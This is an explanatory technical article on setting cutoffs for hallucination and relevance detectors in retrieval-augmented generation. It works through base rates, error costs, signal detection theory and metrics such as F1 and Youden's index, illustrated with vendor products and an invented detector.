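# Choosing cutoffs for hallucination and relevance detectors when base rates shift

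## What a grounding check does and what its cutoff decides

A grounding check is a program that scores how well an AI-written answer is supported by its source documents. It usually runs before the user sees the answer, and many checks also score whether the answer addresses the question. The operator has to choose a cutoff, the score at which the system switches from passing answers to flagging or blocking them. A good cutoff depends on how often answers are bad and how much harm each kind of mistake does, and both can change after the operator has chosen.

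These checks are used mostly in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a search step fetches passages from a chosen collection, such as a bank's fee schedules, and adds them to a language model's prompt. The model then writes the answer, but it can still include claims that the passages don't support. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) gives figures from RAGTruth, a collection of nearly 18,000 answers in which human annotators marked the unsupported words. GPT-4 wrote something unsupported in 9.3% of its test answers, and two weaker models did so in more than half of theirs. All six models in the collection date from 2023, so the figures are a poor guide to current systems, but they show how much the rate can vary between models that work from the same documents.

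### Grounded and relevant

An answer can fail in two separate ways. *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, the Amazon Web Services (AWS) user guide to a check sold as part of Bedrock Guardrails, illustrates them with an example. The source says that London is the capital of the UK and Tokyo is the capital of Japan. A user asks for the capital of Japan.

"The capital of Japan is London" addresses the question but contradicts the source, so it is relevant but ungrounded. "The capital of UK is London" agrees with the source but doesn't answer the question, so it is grounded but irrelevant. "It is raining outside" is both ungrounded and irrelevant.

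Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* describes a grounded response as one that keeps to the given information and avoids speculation. That information does not have to be true, so an answer that repeats an old fee from an out-of-date fee schedule is grounded. A correct fact from the model's training counts as ungrounded if the passages do not contain it. "Hallucination" has many meanings in the wider literature, but here it means only an ungrounded answer.

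The failures that matter in practice are less obvious than the London and Tokyo example. In a second AWS example, a bank's source text lists 23.99% as the charge for late credit card payments. A customer asks about the transaction charge on a credit card, and the answer given is 23.99%. That answer is on topic and its number appears in the source, but it is ungrounded because the source gives that number for late payments, not transactions.

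### Where the score comes from

Several kinds of detector can score an answer. An entailment model is a classifier trained to judge whether one text follows from another. It takes the passages and the answer and returns a single score. A span classifier learns from answers whose unsupported words are marked. It scores each word or word-piece of a new answer, and the highest of these scores can serve as the score for the whole answer. A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model instructed, for example, to answer yes or no to whether any part of the text lacks support. Its score is the probability it gives to "yes".

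Probes use a model's internal states instead of its verdict. Rathmayr and colleagues run the passages, question and answer through a separate observer model, which generates no text. They average its activations over the answer at one middle layer and fit a logistic regression to the averages. Earlier probes needed the activations of the model that wrote the answer, so they could not check answers from models behind a closed interface. This method can, because it uses the observer's activations instead.

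*SIRIN* (Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues, 2026) is a toolkit that puts many detectors behind one interface. It adds uncertainty estimates, which use the writing model's confidence in its words. It also includes a check, run before the model writes an answer, of whether the passages contain enough information to answer the question.

These methods' scores do not all measure the same thing. *GSAR* (2026), a paper on checking multi-agent AI systems, describes two common tools. RAGAS has a judge split the answer into statements and reports the share that the passages support. TruLens has a judge score groundedness and relevance to the question separately. A RAGAS score of 0.95 may therefore come from an answer with nineteen supported statements and one invented dosage. A span classifier that reports its highest span score could rate the same answer as very risky.

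### The controls that operators get

Bedrock returns a grounding score and a relevance score for each answer, and the operator sets a minimum for each, from 0 to 0.99. In the guide's example, both minimums are 0.7, and the system blocks any answer that scores below 0.7 on either. The operator also chooses what happens to an answer that fails. According to AWS's reference page *GuardrailContextualGroundingFilterConfig*, BLOCK replaces the answer with a fixed message, while NONE leaves it unchanged and only reports the detection. NONE lets an operator collect scores from live traffic without withholding answers from users.

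Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a service that compares an answer with a set of reference texts. It treats each sentence as one claim and counts a claim as grounded only if the texts support all of it. In one example, the answer correctly names the director of *Titanic* but then says that the film "starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet". The service gives that sentence no citation, even though Winslet did star in the film, and scores the whole answer 0.54, against 0.99 for an answer with no such error. Users can adjust the citation threshold, which sets how strong the evidence must be before the service cites a text for a claim. Google Cloud's *CheckGroundingSpec*, the current reference page, gives the default as 0.6. The service never receives the user's question, so it cannot check relevance.

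A third product scores in the opposite direction from those two. OpenAI's *Hallucination Detection* documents a prompted judge whose score rises with the likelihood of a hallucination. Raising the threshold in OpenAI's library therefore makes the check laxer, whereas raising it on Bedrock makes the check stricter.

Everything below uses a risk score, where a higher number means the answer is more likely to be bad. A Bedrock score *s* becomes a risk score of 1 − *s*, so a Bedrock minimum of 0.7 becomes a cutoff of 0.3. OpenAI's cutoff of 0.7 stays the same. Although both manuals use 0.7, their scales run in opposite directions, so an operator who switches products cannot reuse the setting.

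Some misses would occur at any sensible cutoff. When OpenAI's judge returns malformed output, the library records a confidence of 0.0 and does not flag the answer. It also attaches an error message, but an operator who logs only the scores and flags will mistake the failure for a clean answer.

### Ten thousand answers

Real detectors have irregular score distributions, so the arithmetic is easier to follow with an invented detector. Its risk scores are normally distributed around 0 for grounded answers and around 2 for ungrounded answers, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The two distributions overlap, so a score such as 1.2 can come from either kind of answer.

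Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 answers are ungrounded, and that the operator flags everything with a risk score of 1 or more.

| | Ungrounded | Grounded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (score 1 or more) | 841 hits | 1,428 false alarms | 2,269 |
| Passed (score below 1) | 159 misses | 7,572 correct passes | 7,731 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all answers that are bad, here 10%. The hit rate is the share of bad answers that the check flags, here 841 of 1,000, or 84%. Medical writers call it sensitivity, and machine-learning writers call it recall. The false-alarm rate is the share of good answers that the check flags, here 1,428 of 9,000, or 16%. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are bad, here 841 of 2,269, or only 37%.

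That last figure surprises people. The check catches five bad answers in six and is right about five good ones in six, and yet most of what it flags is fine. The reason is that there are nine times as many good answers to make mistakes about. The hit rate and the false-alarm rate each stay within one column of the table, so the mix of answers does not affect them. Precision combines the columns. With *b* for the base rate, *H* for the hit rate and *F* for the false-alarm rate:

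$$\text{precision} = \frac{bH}{bH + (1-b)F}$$

The check is still useful. If the system blocks every answer the check flags, the share of ungrounded answers among those that reach users falls from 10% to about 2%, but the system also blocks 1,428 grounded answers.

### Moving the cutoff

The operator can lower the cutoff to catch more or raise it to annoy fewer people. The same detector on the same 10,000 answers gives these results:

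| Cutoff | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 933 | 67 | 2,777 | 93% | 31% | 25% |
| 1.0 | 841 | 159 | 1,428 | 84% | 16% | 37% |
| 1.5 | 691 | 309 | 601 | 69% | 7% | 53% |
| 2.0 | 500 | 500 | 205 | 50% | 2% | 71% |

Moving the cutoff from 1.0 to 0.5 catches 92 more ungrounded answers but also flags 1,349 more good ones, or roughly fifteen for each extra catch. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which the table doesn't show.

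A detector's ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots its hit rate against its false-alarm rate at every possible cutoff. The usual summary of the curve is the area under it, or AUROC. Google's *Classification*, a unit of its machine-learning course, explains that this area equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good one. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The invented detector has an area of 0.92. When the scores of good and bad answers follow normal distributions of equal width, a simpler measure is d-prime, the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, which is 2 for this detector.

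Both numbers measure discrimination, which is how well the scores separate bad answers from good ones, and neither changes when the cutoff moves. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, based a general account of yes-or-no diagnosis on discrimination, which they illustrated with mammography. A radiologist who acts whenever the estimated probability of cancer reaches 5% might catch 80 of every 100 cancers and alarm 20 of every 100 healthy women. Acting at 2% would catch 95 and alarm 50, although the radiologist would be no better at telling cancers from healthy tissue.

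Swets and colleagues therefore distinguish two ways to improve a diagnosis. One is to get better evidence, so that the two distributions overlap less. The other is to set the cutoff where decisions do the most good with the available evidence. Suppose an engineer improves the invented detector until ungrounded answers average 3 instead of 2. With the cutoff at 1.5, it now catches 933 ungrounded answers and raises 601 false alarms. No cutoff gives the old detector both results, because catching 933 would raise 2,777 false alarms, and limiting false alarms to 601 would let 309 ungrounded answers through.

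Tests of real detectors show why the two need separate attention. Rathmayr and colleagues ran several detectors on the same 2,700 RAGTruth answers, 34.9% of which were ungrounded. They reported each detector's AUROC and its F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and hit rate) at a default cutoff of 0.5.

| Detector | AUROC | F1 at a cutoff of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment model (MiniCheck) | 0.663 | 0.577 |
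| Prompted judge (Qwen2.5 3B) | 0.661 | 0.239 |
| Span classifier (LettuceDetect-large) | 0.864 | 0.792 |
| Probe (reading Qwen2.5 14B) | 0.894 | 0.763 |

The entailment model and the judge discriminate about equally badly, but their F1 scores are far apart. The judge apparently almost never answered "yes", so hardly any of its scores reached 0.5. Flagging all 2,700 answers would have given an F1 of 0.52, more than twice the judge's. Lowering the cutoff could raise the judge's F1 considerably, but the judge would still discriminate poorly.

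In the last two rows, the probe ranks answers better than the span classifier but does worse at a cutoff of 0.5. The choice of cutoff does not explain the gap here. Rathmayr and colleagues found that no other cutoff would raise the probe's F1 by more than 0.006, which is too little to match the span classifier. The two ROC curves must therefore cross, with the probe better on average over all possible cutoffs and the span classifier better in the region where F1 is high. An operator works at only one point on the curve, so a larger area under it does not quite guarantee a better check.

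The ranking of the four types in these rows is also provisional, because the judge was a small model with a single untuned prompt. Parchiev and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini as a judge on the same benchmark, one task at a time and with no special training, and got areas under the curve between 0.82 and 0.89. A 4-billion-parameter judge they trained on the benchmark's annotations reached 0.92 to 0.94 and beat every probe in their comparison.

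### What the vendors' advice leaves out

An operator who has bought a detector mostly has to accept its discrimination as given but can choose the cutoff. Vendors offer little guidance on that choice. AWS tells users to select "an appropriate threshold for your uses" and calls 0.7 a reasonable starting point for conversational applications on one of its service tiers. Its launch post, *Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock can now detect hallucinations* (2024), adds that a customer-facing finance application may need a high threshold because it has less tolerance for inaccurate content. The post then sets grounding at 0.85 and relevance at 0.5 without giving a reason for either. OpenAI also suggests starting at 0.7, then raising the cutoff to avoid borderline flags or lowering it to catch subtler errors.

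This is all correct about which direction to move the cutoff, but an operator can't use it to decide how far, because it leaves out the harm of withholding a good answer. Bank customers have little tolerance for being told the wrong fee, yet a customer who asks about a fee and gets a refusal is also worse off, and may phone a call centre instead.

The base rate is also missing. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, another unit of the machine-learning course, warns beginners that 0.5 is a bad threshold when one kind of error is worse than the other or when one class is much rarer. Rathmayr and colleagues likewise conclude that a deployment of their probe has to set its own threshold if its base rate differs from the benchmark's.

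Published performance figures do not fill the gap. According to AWS's launch post, the check filters over 75% of hallucinated responses. The post gives no false-alarm rate with this hit rate, and blocking 75% of answers at random would also stop 75% of the bad ones. OpenAI publishes more, including ROC curves and the precision of its judge at several hit rates. With the default model and a required hit rate of 80%, precision is 0.806, but half of the 300 test statements were bad by design. If the base rate were 10% and the hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same, the formula above gives a precision of about 0.32, so about two flags in three would fall on good answers.

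A bank that follows AWS's advice will raise its threshold, but AWS doesn't say how far. The only limit it states is the control's maximum setting of 0.99, because a threshold of 1 would block everything.

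## From the costs of errors to a cutoff

In the cutoff table, lowering the invented detector's cutoff from 1.5 to 1.0 catches 150 more ungrounded answers and flags 827 more good ones, or about five and a half good answers for each extra catch. Lowering it again from 1.0 to 0.5 flags about fifteen good answers for each extra catch. If letting one ungrounded answer through does as much harm as blocking nine good ones, the operator should lower the cutoff to 1.0 but not to 0.5.

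Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for electronic signals such as radar, provides a formula for the exact cutoff. Swets and colleagues credit the formula to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who published it in 1954.

### Deriving the rule

Take a single answer and let *p* be the probability, given its risk score, that it is ungrounded. The system can flag or pass it, and it can be ungrounded or grounded, so there are four outcomes. Write $V_H$ for the value of a hit, $V_P$ for the value of a correct pass, $C_M$ for the cost of a miss and $C_{FA}$ for the cost of a false alarm. On average, flagging the answer is worth $pV_H - (1-p)C_{FA}$ and passing it is worth $(1-p)V_P - pC_M$. Flagging is the better choice when

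$$\frac{p}{1-p} \ge \frac{V_P + C_{FA}}{V_H + C_M}$$

The left side is the odds that this answer is ungrounded. Bayes' rule splits those odds into the odds before scoring, $b/(1-b)$ for a base rate *b*, and the likelihood ratio of the score. The likelihood ratio compares how readily ungrounded and grounded answers produce a given score. On a graph of the two score distributions, it is the height of the ungrounded curve at that score divided by the height of the grounded curve. Moving the base rate to the right side gives the rule:

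$$\text{flag when the likelihood ratio} \ge \frac{1-b}{b} \times \frac{V_P + C_{FA}}{V_H + C_M}$$

The likelihood ratio at a cutoff also equals the slope of the ROC curve at the matching point. As an operator lowers the cutoff, they move up the curve and gain fewer hits for each additional false alarm. They should stop where the slope has fallen to the value on the right-hand side.

An operator should require stronger evidence before flagging a problem when the problem is rare, and weaker evidence when missing it would do serious harm. Swets and colleagues describe a case where these two considerations conflict sharply, the inspection of aircraft wings for cracks. A missed crack endangers lives, while a false alarm only takes a plane out of service, so based on these harms alone, inspectors should flag on slight evidence. But cracks are so rare that a lenient cutoff would ground an unworkable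 number of sound planes.

Swets and colleagues use the early HIV tests as an example of cutoffs that nobody worked out this way. Each manufacturer chose its own, with no published reason that they could find. One test caught 95% of infections with a false-alarm rate of 17%, and another, about equally good at telling the two groups apart, caught 92% with a false-alarm rate of 5%. The manufacturers had chosen these cutoffs for screening donated blood, and they stayed the same when clinics began using the tests to diagnose people. *Better Decisions through Science* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000), a magazine version of the argument, calls discarding a good pint of blood "a cheap mistake", but alarming a healthy person is a more serious one.

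The base rates differed even more than the costs. Among the groups tested, estimated infections ranged from 30 per 100,000 in low-risk blood donors to 45,000 per 100,000 in visitors to methadone clinics. If costs stayed constant, that difference alone would move the required likelihood ratio from about 3,000 to nearly 1. Swets had made the same case in a 1992 paper on choosing thresholds for high-stakes diagnosis. He calculated that if a company screened its employees, six of every seven who tested positive on both the screening and confirmatory tests would not have the virus.

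Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) apply the same formula to people who check AI-assisted work for unsupported statements, in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*. They warn that a test that scores only hits rewards checkers for being too suspicious, because a checker who objects to everything would catch every unsupported statement.

### The cutoff for the invented detector

For two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and averages of 0 and d-prime, the likelihood ratio at a risk score *x* is

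$$e^{d'x - d'^2/2}$$

This rises steadily with *x*, so a single cutoff carries out the rule. If β is the likelihood ratio that the rule requires, the cutoff is

$$x^* = \frac{d'}{2} + \frac{\ln \beta}{d'}$$

The invented detector has a d-prime of 2, and 10% of answers are ungrounded, so the odds against an answer being ungrounded are 9 to 1. A miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, so the cost fraction is 1/9. Multiplying the odds by the cost fraction gives a β of 1, which puts the cutoff at 1.0, midway between the two averages, where the curves cross.

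This is the cutoff that gave 159 misses and 1,428 false alarms in 10,000 answers, a rate of about 16% for each type of error. If each miss counts as nine false alarms, the total is equivalent to about 2,856 false alarms. Blocking every answer would be equivalent to 9,000, and so would running no check.

Scurich, John and Burns, in *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory*, apply the same arithmetic to choosing airline passengers for faster screening. They too find error rates of about 16% when d-prime is 2 and the required likelihood ratio is 1. They point out that the ratio is 1 whenever the costs exactly offset the base rate, for example when one group makes up a quarter of the passengers and wrongly classifying its members costs three times as much.

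Operators seldom know the cost ratio precisely. The next table shows what happens if the true ratio is 9 but the operator sets the cutoff for a different ratio.

| Ratio assumed | Cutoff | Misses | False alarms | True cost | Excess over the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.10 | 539 | 161 | 5,015 | 76% |
| 3 | 1.55 | 326 | 546 | 3,481 | 22% |
| 6 | 1.20 | 213 | 1,031 | 2,945 | 3% |
| 9 | 1.00 | 159 | 1,428 | 2,856 | none |
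| 18 | 0.65 | 89 | 2,311 | 3,112 | 9% |

Assuming that a missed ungrounded answer is 6 times as costly as a false alarm, when it is actually 9 times as costly, raises the total cost by only about 3%. The resulting higher cutoff lets through 54 more ungrounded answers but wrongly flags 397 fewer good ones. That is about seven fewer false alarms for each extra miss, close to the nine needed to offset it. The added cost grows quickly as the assumed ratio moves further from the true one, and treating the two errors as equally bad raises the total by three-quarters.

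A d-prime of 2 is optimistic for many detectors. Scurich and colleagues reproduce published values for common diagnostic tests, and most fall between 1 and 2. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) describes a hallucination detector whose scores for correct and wrong answers fit two normal curves of almost equal width. The means are 0.034 apart and the standard deviations are about 0.048, which gives a d-prime of 0.7.

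With the running example's base rate and costs, a detector that weak would reduce the cost only from 9,000 to about 6,500. If a miss cost the same as a false alarm, the rule would set the cutoff so high that the detector caught about 3 of every 1,000 ungrounded answers. Its scores are almost never strong enough evidence to overcome odds of 9 to 1, so an operator with those costs would lose little by switching it off.

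### The same rule for a probability

Some detectors report a calibrated probability, a score *p* such that a share *p* of the answers given it are bad. The base rate is then already inside the score, and the rule needs only the costs. Measure the cost of each error against the correct decision for the same answer, so that $C_M$ stands for the whole of $V_H + C_M$ and $C_{FA}$ for the whole of $V_P + C_{FA}$. The rule becomes

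$$\text{flag when } p \ge \frac{C_{FA}}{C_{FA} + C_M}$$

For a ratio of 9, the cutoff is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. This is the same decision as before, since an answer with a risk score of 1.0 from the invented detector has a 10% chance of being ungrounded. Such an answer is probably fine, and a reviewer who saw only that answer might wonder why the system blocked it. But on average, one in ten such answers is ungrounded, so blocking ten of them causes nine false alarms, which do as much harm as the one miss caused by passing them all.

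*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) states this result as a theorem, assuming that the base rate does not change between training and use. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) uses the formula instead of a fixed 0.5 to decide which security alerts analysts should see. It also escalates uncertain alerts that fall slightly below the cutoff. If the cost of a miss already includes all the harm from a missed attack, this extra rule adjusts for the same harm a second time.

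The formula works only on real probabilities. A judge's confidence of 0.1 or a Bedrock score of 0.9 can't be read as a 10% chance of an ungrounded answer unless a check against labelled answers confirms it.

### Finding the ratio

In *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric*, Sarmah, Li and colleagues (2024) of the asset manager BlackRock recommend that the operator first list where the system will run and what legal, financial, reputational or other harm its errors could do. The operator then asks the people responsible how much of that harm they will accept. The paper leaves open how to measure that tolerance.

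Suppose a bank's assistant answers questions about fees. A wrong fee that reaches a customer leads to a bad decision, a complaint and perhaps a refund. Blocking an answer leads to a phone call, whether the answer was correct or ungrounded. If the bank puts the harm of a wrong fee at 10 and of a refusal at 1, blocking an ungrounded answer saves 10 − 1 = 9 and blocking a correct one loses 1, so the ratio is 9. If a refusal did 4 units of harm because the phone queue was an hour long, the ratio would be (10 − 4)/4 = 1.5. Replacing a bare refusal with a link to the right page of the fee schedule reduces the harm of each block, so the bank can justify a lower cutoff with the same detector.

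*From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (2026), on detecting atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), includes the same subtraction. Its cutoff uses the costs of all four outcomes, including the cost of treatment when the diagnosis is correct.

Relevance needs its own ratio, usually a much lower one, because irrelevant answers are easier to notice. A customer who asks about a fee and reads about opening hours can see that something went wrong, but a wrong fee looks just like a right one. If an irrelevant answer does 1.5 units of harm and a refusal does 1, blocking an irrelevant answer prevents a net 0.5 units of harm, while blocking a relevant one causes 1 unit. The ratio is 0.5, so the system should block only answers that are at least 67% likely to be irrelevant. AWS sets a stricter minimum for grounding than for relevance, which is consistent with this, though it doesn't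 explain the choice.

People find it easier to compare two errors than to put a money value on either, and Swets and colleagues accept a ratio when money values are missing. An interviewer can ask how many correct answers the bank would withhold to stop one answer with a wrong fee, or how high the probability of error must be before the bank withholds an answer. In a medical example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20% treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Asking both questions reveals inconsistent preferences. A manager who would withhold nine good answers to stop a bad one, but would withhold an answer only if its risk of error were at least 50%, has given ratios of 9 and 1.

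The cutoff an operator already uses also implies a cost ratio, the one for which that cutoff would be best. It equals the odds against an ungrounded answer divided by the likelihood ratio at that cutoff. At a cutoff of 1.5 the invented detector's likelihood ratio is 2.7, so an operator using this cutoff is acting as if a miss were as bad as 9/2.7, or about 3.3, false alarms.

Herzog (2016), in *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions*, inferred how 28 emergency physicians weighed one error against the other from their triage decisions for trauma patients. The implied weight ran from 16 to 45 across the middle 90% of the range, so it varied almost threefold between physicians. An inferred ratio is useful for starting a discussion, but it is weak evidence of what anyone wants. For example, an operator who kept a vendor's default cutoff of 0.7 may not have considered the costs of errors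 at all.

One ratio is rarely right for a whole product, because the stakes depend on the question. *Removable Defects* (2026) calls the threshold "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant". The atrial fibrillation paper sets separate cutoffs for patients with different risks of stroke. The best cutoff on the probability of atrial fibrillation is 0.381 at a stroke risk of 2.5%, 0.293 at 3.7% and 0.218 at 5.5%, which correspond to ratios of about 1.6, 2.4 and 3.6. A bank could likewise use a ratio of 9 for questions about fees and 2 for questions about branch opening hours, which give cutoffs of 0.10 and 0.33 on calibrated probabilities.

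### What 0.5, Youden's index and F1 assume

Many operators set the cutoff with a standard rule, without considering the costs of errors. Each such rule implies a cost ratio.

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, a cutoff of 0.5 on a calibrated probability is correct, and so is any cutoff that maximizes accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right. For the invented detector, such a cutoff gives the results in the first row of the table above, where the cost of errors is high and the check misses more than half of the ungrounded answers. The assumption that both errors are equally bad is widespread. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At two of the conferences, accuracy was the most common measure for yes-or-no classifiers and appeared in more than half of the papers that evaluated one.

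Youden's index is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, and medical researchers often choose the cutoff that makes it largest. The index gives equal weight to the two rates, even when the groups differ in size. With 1,000 ungrounded and 9,000 grounded answers, one percentage point of the hit rate is 10 answers and one point of the false-alarm rate is 90, so the index counts one miss as much as nine false alarms. *Context‐Specific Montreal Cognitive Assessment Cutoffs for Cognitive Impairment in Parkinson's Disease* repeats the usual description, which Youden himself used, that the index gives equal weight to false positives and false negatives, but this is true of their rates and not, in general, of their counts.

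*A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) proves that, in general, the index implies that a miss costs (1 − *b*)/*b* times as much as a false alarm, where *b* is the base rate. One miss counts as much as three false alarms when a quarter of patients have the disease, but only a third as much as one false alarm when three-quarters have it. Smits doubts that any doctor's values change like this, and gives the example of an oncologist who would have to judge a missed lung cancer differently in men and in women because the disease is more common in men.

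In the running example, Youden's index picks the right cutoff, 1.0, because the true cost ratio happens to equal the odds. On the RAGTruth test answers, 34.9% of which were ungrounded, using it would mean counting a miss as only 1.9 false alarms. Even people who know the theory slip into using it. Scurich and colleagues choose the best score in their introductory table by adding sensitivity and specificity, which is Youden's rule, but later in the same report they insist on a formula with explicit costs and base rates.

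Hallucination detectors are usually tuned to maximize F1. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that, on calibrated probabilities, the cutoff that maximizes F1 is always half the maximum F1. F1 equals twice the number of bad answers flagged, divided by the number of flagged answers plus the number of bad answers. Flagging one more answer with probability *p* of being bad adds 2*p* to the numerator, on average, and 1 to the denominator. That raises F1 only if 2*p* is larger than the current F1, which means *p* must be more than half of it.

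The best F1 for the invented detector at a 10% base rate is 0.61, so the rule flags answers with a probability of at least 0.31, which is a risk score of 1.69. That cutoff would be right if a miss were as harmful as about 2.3 false alarms. At the true ratio of 9, it makes the cost about a third higher than the minimum. If the operator had tuned the same detector on a test set where half the answers were ungrounded, maximizing F1 would have given a risk score cutoff of 0.84. The mix of answers chosen for the test would have moved the cutoff, even though the harm of each error was the same.

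Lipton and colleagues also found that when a cutoff is chosen to maximize F1, whether an item gets flagged depends on what else is in the batch. An item with a 10% chance of being positive passes the cutoff if every other item is less likely to be positive, but fails it in a large batch where all the others stand at 50%, because the cutoff there is about 33%. They also found that if a detector carries no information, flagging everything maximizes F1, however rare the problem is. An operator who hasn't noticed that a detector has stopped working could therefore retune it for F1 and end up blocking every answer.

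### When nobody can name the costs

The obvious objection to deriving a cutoff from costs is that the costs are guesses. The damage a wrong fee does to a customer's trust has no market price, and the people affected may disagree about it. Swets and colleagues cite a survey that asked medical directors at AIDS testing centres how likely infection had to be before they would advise a patient against pregnancy. For 43% of the directors, a probability above 15% was enough, but another 30% would wait for 95%. Those two positions imply cost ratios about a hundredfold apart. Swets and colleagues also note that no court has ever said how many safe people it would confine to prevent the release of one violent patient.

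They reply that any cutoff implies some ratio of costs, even if nobody states it, and that stating the ratio at least gives critics something to correct. They are right, but this doesn't help an operator find the ratio. Smits goes too far in saying that a qualitative sense of which error matters more is enough. In the running example, an operator who knows only that misses are worse might pick a ratio of 2 when the true ratio is 9, and would then incur a cost 39% higher than necessary. The operator needs at least a rough number. Three other methods require less of the operator.

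An operator can choose a cutoff by fixing the highest acceptable false-alarm rate and catching as many bad answers as possible within it. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that no rule does this better than a cutoff on the likelihood ratio. *HALMES* (2026), a system that steps in when a vision-language model is likely to hallucinate, uses thresholds chosen this way. Its developers kept the cap low because allowing more false alarms led to unnecessary interventions, which increased hallucination errors.

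For the invented detector, a cap of 10% puts the cutoff at 1.28 and makes the total cost of errors 6% higher than the minimum. A cap of 5% puts the cutoff at 1.64, lets 361 ungrounded answers through and makes the total cost 30% higher than the minimum. The stricter cap makes sense only if a miss is about 2.5 times as bad as a false alarm. An operator can ask whoever set the cap whether they agree with that ratio.

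Caps also require careful wording. Sarmah and colleagues suggest that an organization willing to accept "only 5% hallucination" should choose the point on the ROC curve with a 5% false-positive rate. A false positive in their paper is a hallucinated answer that passes, which is called a miss here. Their method therefore limits the share of *hallucinated answers that get through*. For the invented detector, it gives a cutoff of 0.36, which blocks more than 3,200 good answers. A manager who says "only 5% hallucination" may well mean that 5% of the *answers users see* can be ungrounded. A cutoff of 1.9 meets that limit and blocks about 260 good answers.

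**A limit set by review capacity.** If staff check every flagged answer and can handle 500 out of 10,000, the operator flags the 500 with the highest scores. For the invented detector, the cutoff is then 2.27, and 395 of the 500 are ungrounded. Flores and colleagues treat this as a different kind of problem, because flagging one answer now means not flagging another. The operator can still use the costs of errors to judge whether the capacity is adequate. The highest-scoring unflagged answer has a 58% chance of being ungrounded, far above the 10% at which flagging becomes worthwhile. If the ratio of 9 also applies to review, checking that answer would on average prevent harm equal to nearly five false alarms, which the operator can compare with the wage for a few minutes' work.

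**A range of ratios.** Decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in medicine in 2006, replaces the single ratio with all the ratios that people might reasonably hold. It scores a check by its net benefit, the number of hits minus the number of false alarms after dividing the false alarms by the cost ratio. In the standard form, with *n* cases and a probability cutoff $p_t$,

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{hits}}{n} - \frac{\text{false alarms}}{n} \times \frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

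The analyst plots this against $p_t$ and compares the check with flagging everything and with flagging nothing, which always scores 0. An operator with a few candidate cutoffs can hold each one fixed and vary only the ratio. The next table does this per 10,000 answers, using the whole numbers from the earlier table of cutoffs.

| Cost ratio | Cutoff 0.5 | Cutoff 1.0 | Cutoff 1.5 | Flag everything |
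|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 365 | 491 | −2,000 |
| 6 | 470 | 603 | 591 | −500 |
| 9 | 624 | 682 | 624 | 0 |
| 19 | 787 | 766 | 659 | 526 |

A cutoff of 1.0 beats the cutoffs on either side of it whenever a miss is between about 5.5 and about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. A compliance officer who puts this ratio at fourteen and a product manager who puts it at six can therefore agree on the cutoff. This seems to me the best answer to the objection, since most real disagreements about the ratio are of that size and not a hundredfold.

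The range has to be narrow enough to settle the choice, and the analyst should fix it before looking at the results. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* fixed its range in advance, using cutoffs from 0.05 to 0.30 for sending a tissue sample to an expert, which correspond to ratios from 19 down to about 2.3. In the table, 0.5 is better at one end of that range and 1.5 is better at the other, so the bank's two managers would have to go back and argue about fees.

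## Measuring the detector and setting the first cutoff

The invented detector came with a base rate and two score distributions, so the cost rule could turn a ratio of 9 into a cutoff of 1.0. An operator with a real detector has to estimate the base rate and distributions from labelled answers. The operator writes down what counts as a bad answer, draws answers from real traffic, has people label them and sets some aside for a final test. The operator uses the rest to estimate both error rates, calibrate the scores and choose a cutoff, then freezes that cutoff and tests it once on the answers set aside.

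### Defining a bad answer

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) shows how much labels depend on the written definition of a hallucination. A person labeled 900 answers to general-knowledge questions as factually correct or not, and language models then labeled the same answers. When the prompt told the models to flag anything the short reference answer didn't support, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 381 answers. It wrongly flagged 76 when a second prompt asked only for contradictions and false claims. Many of the extra flags fell on true details that the reference answers left out.

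A grounding check needs the first definition, because a true statement that the passages don't contain is still ungrounded. The definition should say so and settle borderline cases before labelling starts. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) lists some typical ones, such as a document that gives a figure as 1000.3 when the answer says 1,000, or a document and an answer that use different names for the same football club.

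Clear rules seem to help labellers agree. Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Valjakka and colleagues' two labellers reached 0.81. The two labellers in *Halluscoring 2026* (2026) followed a written protocol and reached 0.94 to 0.98, but they also had verified answers and evidence to compare against, which a bank's labellers will often lack.

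### Drawing and labelling the answers

The sample should be a random draw from the system's own traffic, taken before the check blocks anything. Cutoffs tuned on other data can fail badly. In *HalluScan* (2026), cutoffs tuned for F1 in subject areas with many hallucinations had F1 scores of 0.82 to 0.85 in similar areas, but 0.06 on commonsense questions, where only 5 of 200 answers contained hallucinations. Flagging all 200 answers would have scored 0.05.

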